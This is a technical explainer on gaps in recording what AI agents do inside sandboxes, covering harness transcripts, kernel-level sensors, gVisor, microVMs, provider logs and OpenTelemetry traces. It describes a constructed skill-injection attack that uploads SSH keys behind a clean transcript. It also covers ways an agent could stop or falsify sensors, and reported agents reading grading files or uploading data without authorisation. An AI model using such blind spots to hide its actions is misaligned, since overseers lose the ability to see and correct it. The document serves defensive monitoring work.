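# Observability gaps in sandboxed AI agent environments

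## What an agent sandbox is and what its records can miss

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program around it carries the action out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Agents write software, search the web and operate online accounts, often with the same permissions as the person who started them. Many developers therefore run them in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits which files, network addresses and passwords the agent's commands can reach. A sandbox does not by itself record what happens inside it. An observability gap exists when an action is missing from the available records or is recorded in too little detail to identify.

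Unauthorised actions by agents range from serious attacks to small steps that nobody would think to look for. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers a serious case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) cites a small one from OpenAI's own disclosures. An agent that already had the correct data on its local disk uploaded it to a public website without authorisation, just so that it could cite a web address. A user who checked the data in the answer would have found nothing wrong with it.

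### The agent loop

The model only produces text, and a program called the harness turns that text into action. Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes this process for the company's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for one action, such as running a shell command. The harness executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model replies with a final message, and a single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

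The transcript, which some papers call a trajectory, is the harness's log of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and returned output. In Codex, each tool call is an entry with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The output follows in a separate entry with the same identifier, so a reader can match every call to its result. The reasoning before the call appears as a short readable summary and an encrypted block meant for OpenAI's servers.

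Some of this can happen outside the sandbox. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the main program executes the tool calls, and only the work they set off, such as a shell command, goes to the sandbox, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool. Tools that the user connects from separate servers must provide their own safeguards, as Bolin notes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives NemoClaw as an example of a design that launches the whole agent in a sandbox. An agent that is said to "run in a sandbox" may therefore have only some of its parts there.

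### One command and the records it can leave

Suppose a user asks an agent to check a small program, and the model requests the shell command `./run_tests.sh`. The script starts Python, reads a settings file, downloads sample data from a public server, runs twelve tests and writes the results to a file. There are four places where someone could record this harmless sequence.

The harness's transcript contains the command, the exit code (a number that indicates success or failure) and whatever the script printed, such as "12 passed". It omits the settings file and the download unless the script printed them. More generally, Bühler and colleagues write that the smallest unit in a transcript is a single action, however many events that action triggers.

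Below the harness is the operating system. Its core, the kernel, controls the machine's files, processes and network connections. To use any of them, an ordinary program has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. On Linux, `execve` starts a program, `openat2` opens a file and `connect` contacts another machine. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *AgentSight*, a tool for watching agents from outside, partly on these three calls. For the test script, a recorder that logs such calls would show that the shell started Python, and that Python opened the settings file, connected to an address and created the results file.

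Engineers can collect these events with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and will not misuse memory. They can attach a program to a system call without changing the agent or its harness, but the sandbox determines which kernel they have to use. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host machine's kernel, while a microVM is a small virtual machine started for one job, with its own kernel.

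The download also crosses the network. If all traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through a server called an egress proxy, the proxy's log can include the destination, time and size of the transfer. It usually does not show which program inside the sandbox requested the data.

Finally, the public server may keep its own log, with the time of the request and the file it sent. The server's operator holds this log, and the owner of the sandbox may have to ask for it. When an agent's actions have consequences outside the sandbox, this log can be the decisive record. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

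The transcript and the system events can diverge widely even in innocent work, as a run recorded by Bühler and colleagues shows. The agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. In one step it ran a short piece of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. The transcript shows one action for that step, while the system calls show 35 connections. In a later step the agent ran a helper script to search Google Scholar, but the script failed because a software component was missing. The system calls established that the script had read its own file and contacted no host, so records at this level can also show that something did not happen.

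System events don't show the purpose of an agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent writing a data analysis script and a compromised agent writing a malicious one leave much the same trace. Similarly, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentLoupe* that whether a write to the file where Linux keeps its scheduled jobs is benign or malicious depends on the request that prompted it. That request is in the transcript, so an observer needs both the transcript and the system events to judge an action.

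### Containment without observability, and the reverse

Observability is how much others can learn about what an agent did, which is separate from containment, the limits on what it can do. UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model can use, and whether it can execute code), host (whether it can break out into the host machine) and network (which outside systems it can contact). A sandbox could score well on all three without keeping any record of the agent's actions.

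The test script, for example, could run in a sandbox with no network connection, where nobody logs system events and the platform deletes the sandbox as soon as the script ends. The script could do very little harm there, but nobody could find out afterwards which files it opened. If a developer instead ran the script directly on a laptop where a recorder logs every system call, it could damage anything the developer's account can change, and the developer would have a detailed record of what it did.

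Isolation and logging do not always go together in software projects. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) surveyed a collection of harnesses and found that 17% had no isolation, 40% logged no security events, and another 35% kept only simple text logs. Even if every project without isolation also logged no security events, at least 23% of the collection had some isolation but no security logging. These figures count projects, not deployments, and an operator can add recording around a harness that has none, so they describe what a builder gets by default.

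A sandbox can both contain an agent and record what it does. *SkillAudit* (2026), a system for assessing skills (packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent), runs its tests in sandboxes that log tool calls and their results, the creation and deletion of files, changes to file permissions, and traffic with external networks. But when a sandbox blocks an action, the steps that depended on it never happen, and an observer cannot learn what they would have been. Bühler and colleagues therefore let an agent carry out the instructions in a compromised skill to the end, inside an isolated microVM, and record each step. This method is useful for deciding whether a skill is safe to use, but it would be unsuitable for running the agent on a machine with real data.

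### Four kinds of observability gap

An agent's action can go unseen because nobody recorded it, nobody can tell which agent run it belongs to, the record was lost or altered, or nobody read the record soon enough. The examples below are invented.

Never recorded:

The test script also copies a folder of customer data to a temporary directory. The transcript contains the command and "12 passed", and nobody was logging file events.

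Recorded but not attributable:

> At 02:14 the account "build-bot" deletes a branch of the company's code.  
> Six agent runs were using "build-bot" at that minute.

Recorded and then lost or altered:

The sandbox stores its event log on its own disk, and the platform erases that disk when the run ends. When someone first asks for the log a day later, it has already been erased.

Recorded but not read in time:

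> At 09:05 the egress proxy logs a large upload to an unfamiliar address.  
> An analyst opens the log three days later.

Attribution, the tying of a recorded event to the agent run that caused it, is probably the least obvious of these problems. Shared accounts and delays both make it harder. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that sets up a scheduled job and exits. When the operating system's scheduler starts the job an hour later, a system-level recorder logs the event correctly, but the new process descends from the scheduler and has no link to the agent, so the event looks isolated. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) finds a similar weakness in the logs that companies already keep. These logs record local actions well but carry no lasting identifier for the task that a person delegated. Without one, an investigator cannot gather the task's events once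 it has spread across several tools, days or cooperating agents.

Unlike in the other cases, the evidence in an unread log exists, and an investigator can still use it afterwards. The gap affects the monitor (the person, rule or model that reads records and raises an alert) and whoever could have stopped the agent.

The remedies also differ, because a second recorder doesn't help if nobody reads the log. Conventional security practice already treats them as separate duties. The main US catalogue of controls is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces its chapter on logging for companies that sell cloud services to the US government. Separate controls require systems to generate audit records (AU-12), evidence that a particular person,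 or a process acting for that person, performed an action (AU-10), the operator to protect records from tampering (AU-9) and retain them (AU-11), and someone to review them (AU-6).

All three of FedRAMP's sets of requirements include generation, protection, retention and review, but only one includes AU-10, the control in that chapter closest to attribution. The review control lets each organisation decide how often to review records. Bühler and colleagues measured a median running time of 103 seconds per task with the fastest of the three models in their reliability tests, so a daily review would reach most such runs long after they had ended.

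### What an investigator has to establish

After an incident, an investigator needs to know what happened and in what order, which run did it, what effect it had, and what reasoning led to it. The NIST control on the content of audit records (AU-3) covers most of this, but not the reasoning. Under AU-3, each record should establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of those involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers also keep reasoning traces by default, as part of the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every component of the harness, with timestamps and identifiers.

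| Question | Record that answers it best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Process and file events, with the network log for outside contacts | Actions appear without the request behind them |
| In what order? | Timestamps from all records, set to a common clock | Clocks a few seconds apart can reverse two events |
| Which run did it? | Run and tool-call identifiers in the transcript, matched to process events | Shared accounts and delayed jobs break the match |
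| With what effect? | The final state of files and databases, and the outside service's log | A final state does not show how it came about |
| On what reasoning? | The transcript's reasoning and the inputs that preceded it | The reasoning may be encrypted, or may not match what drove the action |

The weakness in the row on effects is larger than it may look. Bühler and colleagues examined tasks on which an agent passed every test in all three runs. In 18% of these cases the agent also did things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it read the files used for grading. The test results would not have revealed either behavior.

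Even a full transcript may not show who took an action. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a web browser and is logged through snapshots of the pages. If someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session, the snapshots may not show whether it was the user or the agent. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep a record of each tool's state before, during and after its use, and of how the agent got access to it.

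A reasoning trace can be very informative. Ezell and colleagues mention OpenAI models that wrote about cheating on a test before they did it. But they caution that written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action, so an investigator has to check it against the other records. Their worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could lead the assistant to reveal private data. The public advisories describe what happened but not why the model complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them and obeyed anyway. To tell which, an investigator would need the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts and outputs, and the model's reasoning traces, none of which were public.

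## Checking what each isolation method lets an observer see

How much an observer can record about an agent depends largely on which kernel handles its system calls. The owner of the host (the machine that runs the sandbox) can record the calls if the host's kernel handles them, but most calls never reach the host if the sandbox has its own kernel. A builder should find out which kernel handles the calls before choosing a sensor (a program that records events and sends them to a store or a monitor), because some sensors will record almost nothing in some sandboxes.

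The example script `./run_tests.sh` leaves different traces under each design.

### Restricted processes and containers

The lightest kind of sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes and has the operating system refuse some of their requests. Developers can do this with Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux they usually use seccomp, which filters system calls, and Landlock, which limits access to files. The processes run directly on the host's kernel, so a sensor on the host, controlled by whoever administers the machine, can record when they start Python, open the settings file, make the connection and create the results file.

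Many companies already run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers, which reports processes, file activity and connections to the security team. CrowdStrike, an EDR vendor, advertises that its sensor captures the commands, scripts, file activity and network connections of every application on a computer, including agents. This is the vendor's own claim, but it is consistent with how EDR works, since an agent's commands are ordinary processes on the computer. In the same announcement, CrowdStrike describes agents' behaviour as indistinguishable from a legitimate user's, so even a complete list of events may still leave the security team unable to tell the agent from the employee.

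In *AI Agent Observability*, Crosley notes that Seatbelt blocks forbidden actions but does not keep an audit trail, and that the eBPF recorder Logira works only on Linux. Crosley's own Mac setup therefore logs tool calls but not system calls. Crosley concludes that macOS has no production-ready equivalent. That is fair for a developer looking for a free tool, but less so for a company, because approved security products can receive process and file events through Endpoint Security, a separate Apple interface.

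A container adds a private view of files, processes and the network, but the host kernel still handles every system call. A host sensor therefore gets much the same events from the test script as it would without the container, although file paths may need translating because they can differ on the host. Containers also make events easier to attribute, because Linux places a container's processes in a control group, a set of processes that the kernel tracks together, and a sensor can label each event with its group. If every run has its own container, the label identifies the run. According to Crosley, Logira relies on control groups to distinguish two simultaneous agent sessions.

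A host sensor is also out of the agent's reach unless the agent escapes the container. However, the agent's programs can make several hundred kinds of request to the host's kernel, and a flaw in how the kernel handles any of them could expose the whole machine, including the sensor and its records. Many operators who run untrusted code therefore put a second kernel between the agent and the host.

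### Why a second kernel hides the agent's system calls

When the test script starts its download in a container, Python makes the system call `connect`, and the host kernel opens the connection. An eBPF program attached to `connect` runs at that moment and records the time, the process and the address.

In a microVM, Python makes the same call, but the guest kernel (the one inside the virtual machine) handles it. The guest kernel builds the network packets and sends them through a virtual network card to the host, which forwards them. No process on the host calls `connect`, so an eBPF program attached to that call on the host does not run.

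Files work in a similar way. The guest kernel finds the settings file in its own file system and requests numbered blocks from the virtual disk, unless they are already in the guest's memory. To start Python, the guest kernel creates the process in memory that the virtual machine already has, so it sends the host no request that would identify the program.

A guest kernel protects the host by replacing several hundred system calls with a handful of simple devices. This gives an attacker inside the guest far fewer ways to attack the host, but it also reduces the number of events a sensor on the host can record. Changing the sensor's settings won't recover the missing events, so an operator has to collect them from inside the guest or from an emulated kernel that exports them, or else make do with what crosses the virtual disk and network card.

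### gVisor: events from an emulated kernel

gVisor, which Google released as open source in 2018, gives a container a second kernel without a full virtual machine. Its kernel is a program called the Sentry, which runs in user space, the part of the system where ordinary programs run. The Sentry answers the container's system calls itself and makes a restricted set of calls to the host kernel when it needs something from the host. A host sensor records the Sentry and those calls. It does not record that Python opened the settings file.

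Falco is an open-source tool that detects threats in containers from their system calls. InfoQ (2022) reported that before version 0.32.1, neither Falco's kernel module nor its eBPF probe could monitor system calls under gVisor. One affected company was the online marketplace Mercari, whose engineer Hiroki Suezawa said in a Sysdig announcement that gVisor's isolation had prevented the company from monitoring its containers with Falco. Sysdig, a security company, worked with Google on a remedy.

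The remedy is to take the events from the Sentry. According to Falco's guide, the Sentry handles each system call as usual and also sends Falco a message through a Unix domain socket, a local channel between programs on one machine. Other tools can also use this feature. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes trace points, places in the Sentry's code that can emit an event, for all system calls and for other events such as a container starting. The security vendor Upwind converts these events into the format of its eBPF events so that customers with both kinds of sandbox can read them together.

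In an article on threat detection, gVisor (2022) explains that the host's operator chooses the trace points for this stream in each session, and that the monitoring process runs isolated from the application and can serve all the sandboxes on a machine. Sharing one process uses fewer resources than running a sensor in every sandbox. However, an operator who leaves out file events to save resources will have no record of the settings file. The stream is also asynchronous, according to gVisor's notes on the code, so the application doesn't wait for the monitor, and an alert may arrive after the action is complete.

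The event stream is reliable only while the Sentry is intact. The Sentry produces the events and is also the part of gVisor that the agent's programs interact with directly, so a program that took control of it could presumably stop the stream or send false events. A host sensor cannot follow normal work inside the sandbox, but it is still useful in this case. The Sentry has little reason to start a shell or open unfamiliar files on the host, so either event would be a strong warning.

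### Firecracker and Kata Containers: a full guest kernel

Firecracker, developed by Amazon Web Services, starts microVMs with very few virtual devices. Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines while letting the usual container management software treat them as ordinary containers. Both give the agent its own Linux kernel, separate from the host's. A sensor on the host therefore records the virtual machine's process and its use of processor time, memory, disk and network, but almost nothing about the programs inside.

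The two projects leave somewhat different traces on the host. Firecracker gives the guest a virtual disk, often backed by a single file on the host, and a virtual network card. It can also write logs and counters, but these describe the virtual machine, not the programs in it. Kata runs a small program in the guest that starts containers and commands when the host requests them. If a harness sends each tool call through this program, the host can log `./run_tests.sh`, but not the Python process the script starts. Kata can also share a folder from the host, in which case a helper process on the host opens files for the guest. A host sensor can then record that the helper opened the settings file, but not which program in the guest requested it.

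**A sensor in the guest** recovers most of the detail. AgentSpy, a system Bühler and colleagues built to record agents in microVMs, works this way. A manager program inside the microVM prepares the task, starts the recorder, runs the agent and gathers the results, and a program outside copies them to the host. Bühler and colleagues found no significant difference in the agent's running time with and without monitoring. This suggests that the recorder adds little overhead for tasks like theirs, although in a fleet of thousands of small virtual machines, each sensor would still use memory and need maintenance.

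AgentSpy starts recording after the last preparation step, so it leaves out the installation of the task's software. This makes sense for a study of agent behaviour, but an investigator who suspected a malicious package would want a record of the installation too. The manager still collects the records if the agent crashes or exceeds its own time limit. But when the overall limit runs out, the program outside the microVM terminates it, whatever stage the run has reached, and any records still inside could be lost. Sending events out continuously would reduce this risk.

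Bühler and colleagues describe their evidence as independent of the agent because it does not rely on the agent's account of itself. In a guest, however, the sensor and the agent share a kernel, and an agent with administrator rights there could stop the sensor or interfere with what it reports. The evidence is therefore trustworthy only if the agent runs under an account that cannot tamper with the sensor and the guest kernel is not compromised. The builder also has to check that the guest kernel supports the sensor, since a kernel stripped down for fast starts may lack eBPF.

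With Kata, it is easy to put the sensor in the wrong place. Operators of container clusters usually install one sensor per host machine, outside every Kata guest. A sensor with enough privileges can record the agent's system calls if Kata places its container in the same virtual machine as the agent, because the two then share a kernel.

**Observation at the virtual devices** requires nothing to be installed inside the guest. The host's operator can copy packets leaving the virtual network card, log writes to the virtual disk, or save the disk's contents after the run for later examination. This method requires the least trust of the three remedies, because the records remain reliable even if the agent controls the whole guest, as long as the host and the software that runs the virtual machine are intact.

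The drawbacks are mainly missing detail and extra analysis. After the test script ran, the disk would contain the results file and the packets would show the public server's address, but neither would show that Python had read the settings file. The data in the packets would probably be encrypted, and an analyst would have to work out from raw disk blocks which files had changed during the run. Storage can also be expensive, since a full disk image is much larger than a list of events.

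A builder who can run both should combine a guest sensor with a network record on the host. The guest sensor reports the programs and file names. If the host records traffic to an address but the guest sensor reports no connection to it, something is wrong with the sensor or the guest, and the operator would not have learned this from the sensor alone.

### Sandboxes rented from a provider

A rented sandbox may use a container, gVisor or a microVM. The customer often can't tell which, and the isolation method may matter less for recording than who runs the machine. The provider controls the host, any sensor on it and the network exit, and decides when the sandbox is deleted. The customer gets the command output and whatever logs the provider offers.

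Some providers let customers use their own sensor. Ona, which runs development environments, can automatically deploy CrowdStrike's sensor to every environment on its Enterprise plan. The sensor runs as a sidecar, a container beside the main one, and reports to the customer's own CrowdStrike console. The customer holds the records but depends on Ona to place the sensor in each environment and give it enough access to the agent's processes.

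Another arrangement runs the agent loop separately from the sandbox. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* mention self-hosted sandboxes for Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent loop. The customer can then choose the kernel and the sensor, but has to maintain the sandbox and still relies on Anthropic for the record of the loop.

### What companies could see of Claude Cowork

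Anthropic's Claude Cowork is an agent for office work that began as a desktop application with a local virtual machine. Its documentation over 2026 shows that what a company can see can change a lot under the same product name.

Anthropic's *Release notes* date Cowork's first research preview, on macOS, to 12 January 2026 and its general availability on macOS and Windows to 9 April. The security firm Pluto Security analysed an early design in which the agent itself ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac and reached the user's files through shared folders. From the host, an observer could see mainly the resources the virtual machine used. Crosley reports that users discovered it through storage warnings. It took up 10 GB of disk space, or 21 GB in one report, and was present even for people who had never turned Cowork on.

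A later design moved part of the agent out of the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, in a version from before August 2026, says that the agent loop, file reads and writes in connected folders, web fetches and local plugin servers all run directly on the device. Only shell commands and code that Claude writes run in the virtual machine. An endpoint sensor could therefore record the application opening a connected file, but not a script opening a file inside the virtual machine. Anthropic confirmed in the same article that endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools could not inspect activity in the virtual machine, and advised companies whose compliance depended on endpoint visibility to account for this before adopting Cowork.

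Anthropic stated that, at that time, audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API (an interface through which business customers retrieve records of use) did not capture Cowork activity. It directed administrators to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting events, which Cowork could use to send events to the customer's own collector. Without this setup, an administrator would have had neither endpoint events from the guest nor a central transcript.

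This changed in August 2026, when the Compliance API began to return transcripts of Cowork sessions. According to the Claude Platform release notes, it covered sessions started on the web or a phone from 3 August and sessions on users' computers from 11 August. Both left beta on 26 August. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists details included with each transcript, such as a verified user ID, an email address and timestamps, which improve attribution.

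The place of execution has also changed. In the current version of Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, which mentions a cut-off of 6 October 2026, sessions run in the cloud by default, and local execution remains for existing desktop deployments. Anthropic creates a temporary sandbox for each cloud session, destroys it at the end, and routes all its traffic through a proxy on Anthropic's side. The agent's commands therefore run outside the reach of a company's endpoint and network tools. Those tools can still record the desktop application's activity when a cloud session requests a local file through it. The article no longer mentions audit logs or data exports, so a company that relies on either should ask about them.

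Anthropic still says that EDR tools cannot inspect the virtual machine or observe cloud sessions, but this may already be out of date for local sessions. Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop* lists a beta setting that lets an administrator supply their company's own EDR sensor package, and refers to "running your EDR sensor in Claude Cowork". This suggests that the sensor runs inside the virtual machine, though the entry does not specify where it runs. No package is installed unless the administrator supplies one.

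#### What the provider's records contain

The new transcripts show what Claude was asked to do and what it returned, not what happened on the device. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that for local sessions, the company builds them on its servers from the requests that reach the Claude API. Like a harness's transcript, they omit whatever a script does without printing it.

The transcripts also leave out the model's reasoning and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the conversation). By default, Anthropic cuts each tool input and each text entry in a tool result to 10,000 bytes, but a reviewer can request up to about 1 MiB. A routine export could therefore omit important lines from a long script or log, even though Anthropic still holds them.

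Anthropic keeps transcripts of local sessions for six years by default, but a customer can set a different period. It captures them only if the customer has the Compliance API enabled, and it excludes sessions under a zero data retention agreement. A request for a particular local session returns the same "not found" error if the session never existed, belongs to an organisation that the reviewer's key can't read, was under zero data retention, or has passed its retention period. The error is therefore not evidence that the session never took place.

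The OpenTelemetry events reach the company as the work happens, and the company decides how long to keep them. According to Anthropic's technical reference, a program on the user's computer normally exports the events for sessions that run there, while Anthropic's servers send the events for cloud sessions. In both cases, the collector receives only what the product sends.

According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, current desktop versions leave the text of prompts, responses and tool inputs out of their telemetry unless an administrator turns on content capture. By default, the test script would appear as a successful tool call with a duration but no command. Some older desktop versions send the content by default, so an update could make a company's records less detailed without anyone there changing a setting. Sessions started on the web or in the mobile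 app send only metadata regardless of the administrator's policy, so a company needs the Compliance API to see their content.

Neither source records system calls in the sandbox. A company that uses both can learn who asked for what, which tools the agent called and much of what the tools returned. To learn what a script did beyond its printed output, the company would need a sensor running alongside the script or a log from the service the script contacted.

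### Comparing the designs and questioning a provider

The table assumes that the sensor works and that its operator has turned on the relevant events. "Content" means the data inside files and messages, not the fact that a program opened or sent them.

| Design and source of records | Processes | Files | Network connections | Content | Who controls the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process or container, host sensor | All | Paths opened and changed | Address and process | Files left on disk; seldom in events | Host's operator |
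| gVisor, host sensor only | The Sentry | Some host files, without the program behind them | Traffic of the whole sandbox | Files stored on the host; mostly encrypted traffic | Host's operator |
| gVisor, exported events | All | Paths opened and changed | Address and process | Little | Host's operator |
| MicroVM, host only | The virtual machine | Disk blocks, or paths in shared folders | Traffic of the whole guest | Final disk; mostly encrypted traffic | Host's operator |
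| MicroVM, guest sensor | All | Paths opened and changed | Address and process | Seldom in events | Whoever builds the guest |
| Rented sandbox, provider's transcript only | Commands in tool calls | Files named in tool calls or output | Contacts named in tool calls or output | Prompts, replies and tool output, possibly cut short | Provider |

A prospective customer can put these questions to a provider, preferably in writing and with a date on the answers:

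1. Which kernel answers the agent's system calls, and do other runs or other customers share it?
2. Which parts of the agent run outside the sandbox, and what records do they leave?
3. Can the customer install a sensor inside? Does it start before the agent's first command, and can the agent stop it?
4. Do the provider's own logs include processes, files and connections, or only tool calls?
5. Which content do the logs omit or shorten by default, and can the customer change this for desktop, web, mobile and scheduled sessions alike?
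6. When the provider destroys a sandbox, which records survive, and does the answer change if the run crashes or times out?
7. How soon do records become available, how long does the provider keep them, and can a reviewer distinguish a deleted record from one that never existed?
8. Will the provider announce changes to the place of execution or the default logging before they take effect?

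## Recording the agent's own steps and finding what they leave out

The harness sends every tool call and receives the output, so it can log an agent's steps in any kind of sandbox, whichever kernel handles the system calls. But it can log only what passes through it, and many harnesses export much less than that by default.

### What to log for each step

A step is one pass through the agent loop, from the prompt to the tool's output. The table lists what a harness should log at each step, with invented values for the test script.

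| Item | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Run, step and call identifiers | Run 4821, step 7, call c-19 | Gather one run's entries and match them to other records |
| Start and end time | 10:14:03.120 to 10:14:11.480 UTC | Place the step among system and network events |
| Model requested and model that answered | "coder-latest", "coder-2026-11-02" | Repeat the run with the same model |
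| Prompt | Reference to a stored copy | Check what the model had read before it acted |
| Reasoning, where available | "Run the tests before changing anything" | Learn the stated purpose |
| Tool name and arguments | shell, `./run_tests.sh` | Know what the agent requested |
| Output and its full length | "12 passed", complete | Know what the model read next |
| Exit status | 0 | Distinguish success from failure |
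| Approval | Allowed by a rule for project scripts | Establish who or what permitted the action |

The harness needs both model names because a provider can point a name like "coder-latest" at a new version at any time. An exit status of 0 can hide an earlier failure, because a shell script normally returns the status of its last command.

It is easy to forget to log approvals. In *The agent observability gap*, Khare recommends logging every permission check, including those that succeed. If a harmful command ran because a rule allowed it, the operator has to change the rule, but if a person approved it, the operator needs to know what that person was shown and how long they took to respond. Not every product records the response time. It is missing from the approval entries in Cloudflare's tracing service for agents hosted on its network, which is covered in InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Agent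 Tracing, with Truncation Limits and Uneven Payload Defaults* (2026).

The log's format also matters. After an agent modified 47 files and the build failed, Khare spent twenty minutes scrolling through terminal output without finding the cause. Separate entries with fixed fields would at least have let Khare list the edits in order.

### Traces and spans

Many harnesses export their steps as traces, a format that software engineers already used to follow one request through many services. A trace consists of spans. Each span describes one operation and has a name, a start and end time, an identifier, the identifier of its parent span, and attributes, which are named values such as the tool's name. The parent identifiers arrange the spans in a tree. A trace of the test run might look like this, with invented durations:

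```
invoke_agent test-checker        14 s
├── chat (requests the command)   3 s
├── execute_tool shell            8 s
└── chat (writes the answer)      3 s
```

OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a recorded turn that lasted 1 minute 37 seconds and produced 24 spans: 3 for agents (a main agent and two subagents it started), 11 for model responses and 10 for tool calls. The spans form a tree that shows which agent made each call. One subagent ran a command for two seconds, and the trace records that command as a single tool span, regardless of what programs it started.

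OpenAI builds these traces after a turn ends, so anyone who wants to interrupt an agent has to follow the live session events. When an agent calls a tool on a separate server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools, the trace stores the response in the "Call" panel. The "Result" panel can be empty, so an investigator in a hurry might mistakenly conclude that the tool returned nothing.

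### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

Traces from different products are much easier to search together if they use the same names. OpenTelemetry, the open standard that Cowork uses for its events, has naming conventions for span types, such as `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool`, and for attributes, such as `gen_ai.tool.name`.

The conventions are widely used but unfinished. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, recounts that vendors invented their own names in 2023, before an OpenTelemetry working group formed in early 2024. Groves considers the conventions a proper specification only since version 1.37, in mid-2025. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that, as of 21 August, they were still marked "Development" there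 and had no official release. Builders should therefore expect names to change, and should store the version of the conventions with the records.

**Missing fields.** OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in a version from before the move, lists the attributes of a tool span, including the tool's name, the call's identifier and an error type if the call failed. The list omits exit status and approval, so a builder has to add both as custom attributes. The attribute for a tool's result is meant for successful calls, so it is unclear where the output of a failed command belongs. OpenTelemetry's separate *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers identity better, with attributes for the agent, the conversation, and both the requested and the responding model.

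**Recording of content is often off by default.** Prompts, tool arguments and outputs can contain passwords or personal data, and they take up a lot of space. OpenTelemetry therefore tells developers not to capture them unless the user opts in. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an administrator has to switch on telemetry and then separately switch on the recording of prompt text and tool arguments, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. On Cloudflare, the default depends on the harness. InfoQ reports that Think stores messages and tool data only if the developer opts in, while Flue stores them unless the developer opts out.

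For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference to it in the span. This suits agent sandboxes because the operator can let many people read the spans and only a few read the content. The references have no common format yet, so the operator should test that an investigator can use them to find the content.

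Monitoring systems often sample traces, keeping only a fraction of them to save money. That is reasonable for measuring speed, but an investigator usually needs one particular run, so an operator who wants traces as evidence should keep all of them.

Support also varies between products. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* reports that Copilot in VS Code emits full traces, Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code exports log events and metrics, with traces in beta. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform in October 2026, also in beta. A company that uses several of these agents may have span trees for some and flat lists of events for others.

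Even products that advertise support can get the details wrong. Groves found that one library, OpenLIT, recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of as separate spans, and that another, Spring AI, sent numbers as text. A search for `execute_tool` spans would find no tool calls from OpenLIT. Groves warns that mismatched names make dashboards show zeros without any error, and advises developers to look at the raw spans. A builder can do this by having the agent run a known command and checking that every expected field arrives. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) notes that adding telemetry to each new framework still takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry is testing whether agents can do much of this work under review by engineers.

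Telemetry can also be missing because someone turned it off. In Claude Code, a developer can turn off a type of telemetry on their own machine unless the administrator has locked that setting, so an empty log does not prove that the agent was idle.

### One entry for everything a command does

Even if a builder fixes all of this and the harness logs every prompt, call and output in full, the transcript would still be incomplete. Each tool call gets a single entry, no matter how much the script it runs does without printing.

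Bühler and colleagues illustrate this with an attack they constructed for the bibliography task. They add one instruction to the skill the agent uses, telling the agent to run a helper script before reporting its results. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and then runs the reference check that the task requires.

| Transcript | System records |
|---|---|
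| The agent runs the helper script, exit status 0 | A shell starts the script |
| | The program `curl` opens a private key file |
| | `curl` connects to an outside host |

Everything in the transcript entry is true. The agent ran the script, and the script finished successfully. But the exit status comes from the reference check, which ran last, and does not reflect the upload. A reviewer who read only the transcript would have no reason to look further, particularly since the script's name suggests routine cache maintenance.

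The second example, which involves no attack, is the lookup program from the real run of the same task. The program had a single entry in the transcript but made 35 connections to Crossref, an average of five per title. Repeated attempts or redirects could explain the extra connections, but we cannot tell from the count alone. The agent connected to Crossref 165 times over the whole run, and 145 and 125 times in two other runs of the task. An operator could not have used the transcript to limit the load on an outside service.

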